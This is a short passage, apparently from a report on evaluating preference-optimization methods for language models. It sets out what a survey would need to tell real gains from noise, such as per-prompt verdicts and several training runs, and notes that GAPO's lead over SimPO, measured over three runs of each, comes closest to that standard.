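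A useful survey would draw papers at random and identify each one's main comparison before looking at the numbers. It would need the verdicts on individual prompts, because for many gains the two published averages aren't enough to show whether the difference exceeds the noise. For claims about methods, it would also need several training runs of both the new objective and its baseline. Of the gains discussed in this report, GAPO's lead over SimPO comes closest to meeting that standard, with three runs of each method.
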